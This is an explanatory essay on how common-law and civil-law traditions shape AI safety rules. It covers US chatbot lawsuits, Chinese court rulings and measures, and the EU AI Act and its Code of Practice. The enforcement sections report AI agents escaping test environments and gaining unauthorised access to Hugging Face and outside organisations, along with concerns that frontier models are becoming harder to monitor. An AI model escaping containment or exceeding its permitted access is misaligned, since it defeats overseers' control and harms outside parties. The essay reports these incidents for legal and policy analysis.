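# How common law and civil law traditions shape the form of AI safety rules

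## The two legal traditions and the forms a safety rule can take

Common law and civil law are the two most widespread families of legal systems in the world. Common law descends from the law of medieval England. Its courts make law as they decide cases, because later courts must follow certain earlier decisions. Civil law descends from Roman law and the codes of continental Europe, and it treats legislation as the primary source of law. Some 150 countries have a civil-law system of one kind or another. (Lawyers also use "civil law" to mean everything that is not criminal law, a sense that plays no part here.)

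Legislatures, agencies and courts in both traditions have begun to set safety rules for AI, meaning legal requirements that aim to keep AI systems from hurting people. Many of these efforts concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most advanced capabilities of their time, built by companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The rules differ considerably in form. The EU has one long regulation, China has a series of shorter measures, and the United States relies heavily on lawsuits. Legal tradition is the obvious explanation, since continental Europe is associated with legislation and the United States with litigation. How far that explanation holds depends on what the traditions require of the people who make law in them.

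### How each tradition makes law

The French Civil Code of 1804 replaced a mix of regional customs and Roman law with one text. Its articles are short and general. The central article on accidents is a single sentence requiring anyone whose fault causes damage to another to repair it. Germany's Civil Code, in force since 1900, is more technical and opens with general concepts that apply to the rest of the code. Other countries copied both. The German code shaped those of Japan and South Korea, and reached China in the last years of the Qing dynasty.

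No legal code covers every case, and two articles of the French civil code address what a judge should do when the code has no answer. Under article 4, in the English translation published by ICNL, a legal non-profit, a judge can be prosecuted for refusing to decide because the law is silent or obscure. Article 5 forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide cases. A French judge must therefore fill the gap, but officially only for the parties to the case.

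In practice French courts have filled large gaps in the code. In 1896 the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, ruled on an explosion that had killed a mechanic on a steam tug. It read half a sentence of the code as making people liable for harm done by things in their keeping, which the drafters had almost certainly not intended. In 1930 the court applied the same half-sentence to a lorry that had injured a girl, and French law on road accidents rested on it for decades. Civil lawyers call a line of decisions that agree in this way *jurisprudence constante*, or settled case law. No single decision binds later courts, but a lower judge who departs from the line can expect to be reversed on appeal.

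In common law a single decision can be enough. A precedent binds the courts below the one that made it, within the same court system, and only on the point that the court needed to decide. Anywhere else it merely persuades. The standard example is *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman said that she had found the remains of a snail in her ginger beer. She had no contract with the manufacturer and no statute helped her. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a manufacturer owes reasonable care to the people who consume its product, and courts across the English-speaking world still reason from that holding. A lawyer who wants to escape a precedent "distinguishes" it, by showing that the new facts differ in a way that matters. A legislature can override it by passing a statute. (The case came from Scotland, whose law mixes the two traditions, which is awkward for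 anyone who likes tidy families.)

### One chatbot, two ways to find the law

In a case before a California court, a man claims that a chatbot nearly killed him by reassuring him about symptoms that needed a doctor. In Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), Scott Winters, a pastor, alleges that ChatGPT-4o diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder, encouraged him to stay in his recliner, and played down groin pain that turned out to be the onset of a massive pulmonary embolism. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

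Winters's lawyers argued that duties courts already recognise apply to the case. One is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards someone who was owed it. The lawyers argued that a "reasonably prudent technology company" would have warned users much more plainly. Another is strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness but applies only to products, so this claim depends on whether a chatbot is a product.

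The nearest decided case is *Garcia v Character Technologies*, about a teenager who died by suicide after long exchanges with a companion chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the claims proceed. Her order, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) traces this reasoning to earlier litigation over addictive social media. Common law develops through this kind of extension, here from social media to a companion chatbot and, if Winters succeeds, to medical advice. But a San Francisco judge need not follow a Florida trial court, and OpenAI has argued in a Florida case over a mass shooting that ChatGPT cannot be a product at all, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable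 For 'Third Party' Crime* reports.

The lawyers also rely heavily on statutes. California bans the practice of medicine without a licence, and a newer provision bars AI systems from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice. The newer provision took effect in January 2026, about six months after the embolism, so OpenAI can easily answer that part of the claim. Under the state's Evidence Code, breaking a protective statute of this kind can raise a presumption of carelessness, and the company must then prove that it took due care. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026) counts eight claims in all. Even the general duty of care is written into California's Civil Code of 1872, although judges have supplied nearly all of its content.

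Families are still filing such cases. The parents of a woman with epilepsy have sued OpenAI over a schedule for tapering off her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that families in San Francisco were still waiting in December to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible.

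A Chinese lawyer with the same client would start with the Civil Code. Article 1165 makes people liable for harm they cause through fault, while other provisions impose strict liability for defective products, so the lawyer must first work out whether the chatbot is a product or a service. In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court decided that one was a service. It dismissed a claim by a user whose chatbot had given him false information about a university campus and then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an account by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, explains the court's reasoning. The court adopted the term "service" from China's Interim Measures on generative AI, added that generative AI lacks the stable, inspectable quality metrics of a product, and concluded that article 1165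 applied. It also worried that strict liability would hold back innovation.

The court then said that reasonable care required the provider to review illegal content strictly, give prominent notice that answers may be wrong, and adopt technical safeguards that meet the industry's normal standard. For health care, it called for higher technical requirements and special protective duties. A patient's lawyer would rely on that passage, though the case concerned a campus and the user had suffered no actual harm. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers treat the duty owed when someone dies as an open question.

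Another Chinese court may disagree with the one in Hangzhou. But, as Chambers notes, the Hangzhou court published its decision as a "typical case", a label Chinese courts give to decisions they offer as models. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news outlet, called it a precedent. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG expects Chinese courts to keep working out case by case what counts as "reasonable measures", a process familiar to American litigators.

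The common law lawyer and the civil law lawyer start from different authorities, but both end up arguing about reasonable care. They may also get opposite answers on whether a chatbot is a product. That difference is hard to attribute to legal tradition, because neither court had a text that settled the question, so each made a choice.

### Three choices that people run together

Common law is usually described as reacting to problems case by case, and civil law as setting out explicit dos and don'ts before problems occur. Enrique Dans describes them this way in an opinion piece for CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, about the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large technology platforms. The description has some truth as an account of habits, but it combines three choices that a lawmaker can make separately.

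- **Who makes the law?** A legislature or an agency can enact it, or courts can develop it through their decisions.
- **When does it apply?** An *ex ante* requirement applies before or while a company offers a system, whether or not anyone has come to harm. *Ex post* liability follows harm or misconduct, through a lawsuit or an enforcement case.
- **How much does it settle in advance?** A rule fixes its content beforehand ("above 10^25 operations"). A standard leaves the content for later ("reasonable care"), and economists have long debated which is cheaper.

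The French Civil Code's article on fault is legislation, but it sets a general standard rather than a precise rule, and it applies only after damage has occurred. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 with 113 articles and 13 annexes, looks much more like an ordinary regulatory statute than the Code does, and both common law and civil law countries pass many such statutes.

Courts can act before harm occurs. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked after his former girlfriend told the court that he would use it to plan threats against her. In November, four non-profits made a much more ambitious request, seeking court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief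 for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They allege that AI agents escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI and hacked an outside platform. A court order is normally a poor substitute for legislation because it binds only the parties, but these parties make up most of the American frontier industry, so an order against them could come closer to having the effect of legislation.

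Three two-way choices make eight combinations. The table gives an AI example of each, with a counterpart from the other tradition. In the example of an ex ante standard from a court, the standard has so far only been requested.

| Combination | AI example | Counterpart in the other tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation, ex ante, rule | EU AI Act: extra duties presumed to apply above 10^25 operations of training compute | California's 2025 frontier AI statute: a threshold of 10^26 |
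| Legislation, ex ante, standard | China's Interim Measures: "effective measures" to improve accuracy | Britain's Online Safety Act: "proportionate" measures against illegal content |
| Legislation, ex post, rule | California's Evidence Code: a presumption of carelessness after breach of a protective statute, as Winters argues | German Civil Code, section 823: liability for breach of a protective statute |
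| Legislation, ex post, standard | Article 1165 of China's Civil Code: liability for fault | California's Unfair Competition Law: a ban on "unfair" business practices |
| Case law, ex ante, rule | The San Francisco order to keep one ChatGPT account locked | Urgent orders from French judges |
| Case law, ex ante, standard | The order for "reasonable safeguards" that Winters seeks | German court rulings that auction sites must take reasonable steps against repeat counterfeits |
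| Case law, ex post, rule | Hangzhou: a chatbot is a service, so strict product liability does not apply | *Garcia*: a chatbot app is a product for claims about its design |
| Case law, ex post, standard | Reasonable care towards a chatbot's users, as Winters argues | Hangzhou: a "dynamically adjustable" duty of care |

Some of these placements are debatable, mostly because legislation and case law are hard to separate. A developer can learn very little from Article 1165 until a court applies it to a chatbot. No row belongs to one tradition by definition. Approval before sale, for example, is also familiar in the United States, where an advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration is considering whether generative AI tools for mental health need review before they reach the market, according to ArentFox Schiff.

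### Where the main jurisdictions stand

Comparative lawyers have largely stopped sorting countries into separate legal families, and now tend to think each legal system draws on several traditions. The usual labels, such as "common law" and "civil law", refer only to a system's dominant tradition.

Most EU members are civil-law countries, and the EU makes much of its law through regulations that apply directly in every member state. But Ireland is a common-law country, and Cyprus and Malta have mixed systems. The EU's Court of Justice has also made a great deal of law. In cases in the 1960s, it established that individuals can rely on EU law in national courts and that EU law prevails over national law, though the treaties had stated neither principle outright.

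The United States is a common-law country, apart from Louisiana's private law, but for about a century most of its law has come from statutes passed by Congress and the state legislatures, and from the detailed regulations agencies write under them. Public officials also bring lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the coordinated cases that eight state attorneys general brought against OpenAI in October 2026. Britain has the common law of England and the mixed law of Scotland, and its Parliament can override either by statute.

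China has had a comprehensive Civil Code since 2021, which puts it with the civil-law countries. That classification leaves out the Communist Party's leadership of the state administration and the role of administrative agencies, which issue the measures that matter most to AI companies. Chinese courts also develop the law to a limited extent. *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) reports that another Hangzhou court ordered two AI providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan for unfair competition over mass-produced fake endorsements.

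South Korea, Japan and Brazil are civil-law countries. Canada is mixed, because Quebec has a civil code for private law and the other provinces follow the common law.

### The positions in dispute

Four positions on AI safety law each support a particular form of rule, and a fifth is that legal tradition probably has little to do with the choice.

- Legislators should write binding requirements in advance, as the EU has done, so that developers know their duties before anyone gets hurt.
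- Regulators should issue narrow rules for one use of AI at a time and revise them quickly, as China has done.
- Courts should set the standard of care through lawsuits, as American litigants are asking them to, because judges can respond to harms that no legislator foresaw.
- Legislatures should enact broad duties and leave companies, regulators and courts to fill in the detail, an approach with support in California, New York, Congress and Britain.
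- Legal tradition explains little about the form of AI safety rules, and politics, institutions and economic interests explain much more.

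## The EU AI Act and the case for writing rules in advance

The EU AI Act is the most comprehensive attempt so far to write safety rules for AI before most of the harm occurs. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, published a draft in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, adopted the final text in 2024, and its rules began to apply in stages in February 2025.

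### The argument for acting first

The simplest reason to write rules in advance is that compensation for a death or a large cyberattack is a poor substitute for preventing it. Supporters of the Act also worry about harms that never reach a court. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, observes that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, and gives hiring as an example. A rejected applicant may not know that software ranked her CV, let alone that it marked women down. Her loss is probably too small to interest a lawyer. An employer could use such a tool for years without facing a claim. Requiring the vendor to test the tool before selling it offers protection that does not depend on an applicant discovering the bias.

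A related argument is that rules written in advance treat people more equally. Lawsuits mostly help people who can afford them, or whose injuries are bad enough that a lawyer will work for a share of the damages. A statute gives a job applicant in Porto the same protection as one in Munich, and it places the same duties on every company that sells AI systems to their employers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis by European rights groups, defends a horizontal law, one that applies across all sectors, on similar grounds. Software in a factory machine can set the pace of work and monitor staff as well as injure them, and machinery law deals mainly with the injuries.

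The EU also has a commercial reason to write rules in advance. Without a shared law, an AI company could face 27 national ones, and removing such obstacles to trade is one of the EU's main purposes.

Companies also benefit from knowing their duties before they act. A developer who owes "reasonable care" may learn exactly what that meant only when a judge rules, after the product has reached the market and injured someone. Supramundane Agency's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026), which is about EU data law, argues that markets need "legible rules and predictable enforcement", and that without them the advantage goes to incumbents who can absorb the uncertainty. The same should hold for AI, provided the rules are legible.

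### Bans and high-risk systems

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Most, such as spam filters, face few or no new duties. At the other extreme, Article 5 bans nine practices. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, including those on social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, untargeted scraping of facial images, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. The ninth, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

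Even a ban can depend on an open-ended standard. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ninth ban. Its Recital 12 (recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law) explains how the ban applies to a company selling an ordinary image generator. The company breaks the ban if the forbidden images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Somebody will have to decide what is reasonable, much as a California court would.

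High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must meet a long list of requirements. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a surgical robot, that already needs an outside safety check, or if it performs one of the tasks listed in Annex III, which covers areas like education, employment, credit, policing and border control. A vendor of CV-sorting software, for example, must run a risk management process, examine its training data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, tell employers how to use the tool, make human oversight possible, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The vendor then assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Some biometric systems and many products need an assessment by a notified body, an independent testing organisation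 that a national authority has approved.

Public bodies, banks and certain other users of high-risk systems must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. The Commission is taking comments on a template for that assessment until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The EU AI Act sets transparency duties for some systems that fall between the banned and the harmless. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and they must label deepfakes.

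### Late standards and a late amendment

The word "appropriate" doesn't tell the CV vendor how accurate its system must be. EU law leaves the answer largely to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that turn an open-ended duty into something an engineer can check. The shared name is confusing, because a legal standard such as reasonable care leaves the duty open-ended.

The Commission starts the process by asking CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies whose members are national standards organisations, to write a standard. Their committees draft it, and the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must accept that its product meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that uses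 its own method must itself show in full that its product meets those requirements.

The Commission asked standards bodies in May 2023 to write the AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that one standard came out that month, on quality management systems for organisations that provide AI. The rest are still in development. Standards bodies also usually sell their documents, which conflicts with the idea that anyone should be able to read the duties the law imposes. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case that began with toy safety, that the Commission had to give access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

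Missing standards got most of the blame for what followed, perhaps too much. Caroli (2025), who helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the Act can legally apply without standards, because companies can show compliance in other ways, but cannot work without national authorities to enforce it. Caroli therefore thinks the member states' delays mattered more. The evidence supports this. Hanane Taidi, head of an association of testing companies, told Euronews (2025) that many governments had missed the August 2025 deadline to name their authorities, and that nobody could approve the testing organisations until they did. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

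In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a wider package of amendments. Caroli warned at the time that bundling the delay with contested changes might push the vote past 2 August 2026, when the original rules were due to start. Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The research service's timeline dates the adoption to 29 May, but the Official Journal gives 16 June for Parliament's vote and 29 June for the Council's decision. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, six days before the original rules were due to start.

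| Provisions | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
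| High-risk systems under Annex III, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### The chapter on general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, and it now contains the rules that matter most for frontier developers. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (Article 53). Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it (Article 54). Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

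Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society from the most advanced capabilities. Nobody can measure this risk reliably before training a model, so Article 51 uses training compute as a stand-in. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it.

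A common estimate of the compute used to train an ordinary language model is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data comes to about 6.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

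The threshold creates only a presumption. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below it based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission can also change the figure through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or within six if either asks for an extension. The figure was still 10^25 in September 2026.

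Article 55 briefly sets out what the developer of a systemic-risk model must do. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The article gives companies little detail on how to meet these duties, so Article 56 directs the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, to encourage codes of practice that supply it.

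### The Code of Practice, duty by duty

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments for developers of systemic-risk models. Signatories agree to:

1. Write a safety and security framework that explains how they will assess and reduce systemic risks, including when they will run evaluations during development. They must give it to the AI Office and review it at least once a year.
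2. Identify the systemic risks of each model. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. Analyse each risk through model evaluations, outside evidence, estimates of likelihood and severity, and monitoring after release. Independent evaluators must normally take part.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria set in advance and a margin for error. If they are not acceptable, the company must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it until they are.
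5. Adopt safety measures that withstand deliberate attempts to get round them, such as filtering training data or releasing the model in stages.
6. Protect the model's weights, the files someone would need to copy it, against specified attackers, including insiders.
7. Send the AI Office a model report that justifies the decision to release. For their most capable models they must update it at least every six months.
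8. Assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company and give the people responsible enough resources.
9. Report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.
10. Keep records for at least ten years, and publish summaries of the framework and model reports where other people need them to reduce risk.

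These duties are mostly procedural. The company writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk, though it has to show its reasoning to the AI Office. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results itself.

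Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show this in some other way. However, following the Code does not give a developer a presumption of conformity. Only harmonised standards do, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. Companies building the most capable AI models therefore have less legal certainty than toy manufacturers, which can use harmonised standards.

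### From notification to a fine

Suppose an American developer plans a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations. It knows the figure before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It could argue for an exception, but at fifty times the threshold it would be unlikely to succeed. The Commission then adds the model to a public list.

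If the company has signed the Code, it evaluates the model at the points its framework sets, decides whether the risks are acceptable, and sends the AI Office its model report at about the time of release. It does not need approval, so the system is much lighter than the one for new medicines. The AI Office may read the report and disagree with it, but the company can sell access in the meantime.

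A few months later, an agent running on the model breaks into another company's servers. The developer has five days to make its first report. The AI Office can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary. Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

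Article 101 allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The company can challenge the fine in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or raise it.

### The first enforcement cases

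Similar break-ins have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. That summer an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to 高.

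The Commission's powers over model providers began on 2 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August and notes that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and continued silence can lead to a fine.

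In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) observes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that in October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. By late November it had sent both companies further questions about the number of incidents, where in the EU they had effects and what the companies had changed since. It was also asking about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. So the Commission moved quickly to the first step of the enforcement process but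 has mostly not gone beyond it.

The cases also suggest a gap in the Act. Under Article 2(8), it does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this puts the companies' testing out of the Commission's reach. The Commission can point out that Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development, and that its own guidelines apply the duties from the start of the main training run. That reply is probably strongest if the escaped model, or an earlier version of it, was already on the market. For a model that no one outside the company has used, the wording of Article 2(8) supports the lawyers' reading. The drafters seem to have assumed that testing would be safely contained. If the lawyers are right, a law that aims to prevent harm in advance does not cover some of the harm that agents can do before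 release.

### Too heavy, or only late?

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the 2026 amendment gave companies more time without fixing the Act's design. One set of standards must cover hospitals, police forces and schools, so a standard that works for one may be close to meaningless for another. Assessments under different EU laws overlap, and few notified bodies can handle all of them. A company that could not comply because a standard did not exist may still be waiting for it in December 2027. Raposo does not accept that this complexity protects fundamental rights, because it favours companies with enough lawyers and money to cope.

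AlgorithmWatch and its partners dislike the amendment just as much, for nearly opposite reasons. They think the Commission should have supplied guidance, money and timely standards, and then enforced the law as it stood. Employers, police forces and public services already use AI in sensitive decisions, so every month of delay leaves people without protections that Parliament and the Council had agreed. They also worry about the precedent, because reopening a statute before it applies gives companies that lost the first argument a second chance to win it.

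Raposo understates how much the amendment changed. It moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into the sectoral law on machinery. It also lets the Commission lift duties that duplicate other product legislation, and requires it to request standards that fit the AI rules to particular products. These design changes partly address Raposo's complaint about one standard for every sector. AlgorithmWatch objects that the machinery change goes too far towards sector-specific rules.

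Raposo also doubts the compute threshold, arguing that only a few frontier developers can confidently tell whether a model crosses it. This objection is weak for companies that train models from scratch, because they pay for the chips, and those that cannot calculate the total compute are nearly always far below the threshold. It is stronger for a company that modifies someone else's model and does not know how much compute went into the original.

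The criticism of the timetable is harder to answer, because it weakens the defenders' own case. Duties that a company can read in advance are less useful if they may change before they apply. A vendor that had spent two years preparing for August 2026 learned in the final weeks that it had sixteen more months, while a competitor that had done nothing was better off. The rules may change again, since the Commission plans a wider "digital fitness check" of EU digital law for early 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre.

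The chapter on general-purpose models has fared better than the high-risk rules. It took effect and became enforceable on time, without harmonised standards. It relies on four broad duties, a voluntary code and one central regulator, whereas the high-risk rules needed detailed technical documents and 27 sets of national authorities before anyone could apply them comfortably. Both were written in advance, but only the general-purpose chapter, which tried to settle less beforehand, is now in operation. That does not show whether it can keep pace with frontier models.

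### What comes from civil law and what does not

Very little of this system comes from the civil codes. The high-risk rules follow a method that the EU has used since 1985 for toys, lifts, medical devices and many other products. Legislators set broad safety requirements, standards bodies write the detail, and the manufacturer attaches the CE mark. Governments adopted the method because writing technical detail into legislation took too long, but the standards for the AI Act are themselves still unfinished. Britain used the method for decades as a member state and kept a close copy after leaving. Ireland, another common-law country, still uses it.

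The Act takes the form of an EU regulation because of the single market. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and it has no general power over AI safety. It adopted the Act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise national laws so that trade can flow between member states. The 2026 amendment relies on the same article.

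The rules for frontier models also have several tools in common with EU competition law, including formal requests for information, binding commitments and fines set as a percentage of turnover. The compute threshold has an American precedent in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations a few weeks before EU negotiators agreed on 10^25.

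Civil law has more to do with where the lawmakers started and how they arranged the text. In a country with a civil code, it is normal for the legislature to act first and try to cover a whole subject in one place. The Act opens with its scope and 68 definitions and then moves from the general to the particular, much as the German code does, though many British and American statutes also begin with definitions. The Act also gives injured people no right to compensation. They must seek it under national law, including the rules that implement the EU's revised Product Liability Directive.

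Judges may still settle some of the Act's most important questions. If a developer contests a fine over a break-in during testing, the Court of Justice might have to decide the scope of Article 2(8). National courts across the EU would have to follow its interpretation, including those in countries whose own codes do not provide for binding precedent.

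## China and the case for narrow rules issued quickly

China regulates AI mainly through short measures, each covering one technology or one kind of service. Government agencies write them, usually without a vote in the legislature. The 2023 measures on generative AI have 24 articles, compared with 113 in the EU AI Act. China still has no national AI statute, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in November.

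### Why a civil code has not led to an AI code

A civil code covers relations between private parties, such as contracts, property and compensation for accidents. Most AI safety duties are owed to the state, and China has no single code for duties of that kind. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass statutes. Below them, the State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, and ministries and agencies issue departmental rules. Most of China's AI measures are departmental rules, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content, led the work on most of them. An agency can write a departmental rule in months if the rule has some basis in an existing statute.

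China built its Civil Code piece by piece too. After several failed attempts to draft a complete code, the legislature passed separate statutes on contracts in 1999, property in 2007 and torts in 2009, then merged them into the Code in 2020. China therefore has an established method of passing narrow laws first and consolidating them later.

The State Council did plan a general AI law. It listed a draft in its work plans for 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 it replaced the item with a promise of legislation for AI's "sound development". Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, argued that the law was no less urgent and that the new wording let lawmakers develop it alongside laws on data, algorithms and particular sectors. Geopolitechs, which translated Zhang's argument in *China's AI Law* (2025), agrees, but also ties the legislation to competition with the United States and doubts that China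 would adopt anything like the EU AI Act. That competition probably explains the delay better than anything in the civil-law tradition.

### The measures so far

*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) gives the dates of the first four measures in the table. The fifth entry is an amendment to a statute.

| Subject | Issued | In force | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | Filing of algorithms; users can switch off personalised recommendations |
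| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | Labels; consent before editing a person's face or voice |
| Generative AI (interim measures) | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Lawful training data; control of illegal output; security assessment |
| Labelling of AI content | 7 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment | 28 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Support for AI research; risk monitoring and safety supervision |
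| Human-like AI services | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | Duties for companion chatbots and similar services |

The agencies issued the synthetic media rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) recounts how the CAC published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and then revised them significantly. The draft required AI output to be true and accurate, which no language model can guarantee. The final text calls for "effective measures" to improve accuracy. It also exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

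The Cybersecurity Law amendment put AI safety into a statute for the first time, though only in general terms. A spokesman for the Standing Committee said the aim was to balance development and security (Cao, 2025, *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI*). The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of network security to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

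In March 2026 regulators issued measures on ethics review. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and some projects affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health also need review by outside experts. The measures on human-like services followed in April. Earlier rules barely covered emotional dependence on a chatbot, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The CAC had published the draft of these measures on 27 December 2025, according to Chambers, so they went from first draft to full effect in 200 days.

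### How a chatbot reaches the public

A company in Hangzhou that has trained its own language model and wants to offer a chatbot to the public has to complete two procedures. One is a filing for the algorithm, and the other is a security assessment and filing for the generative AI service.

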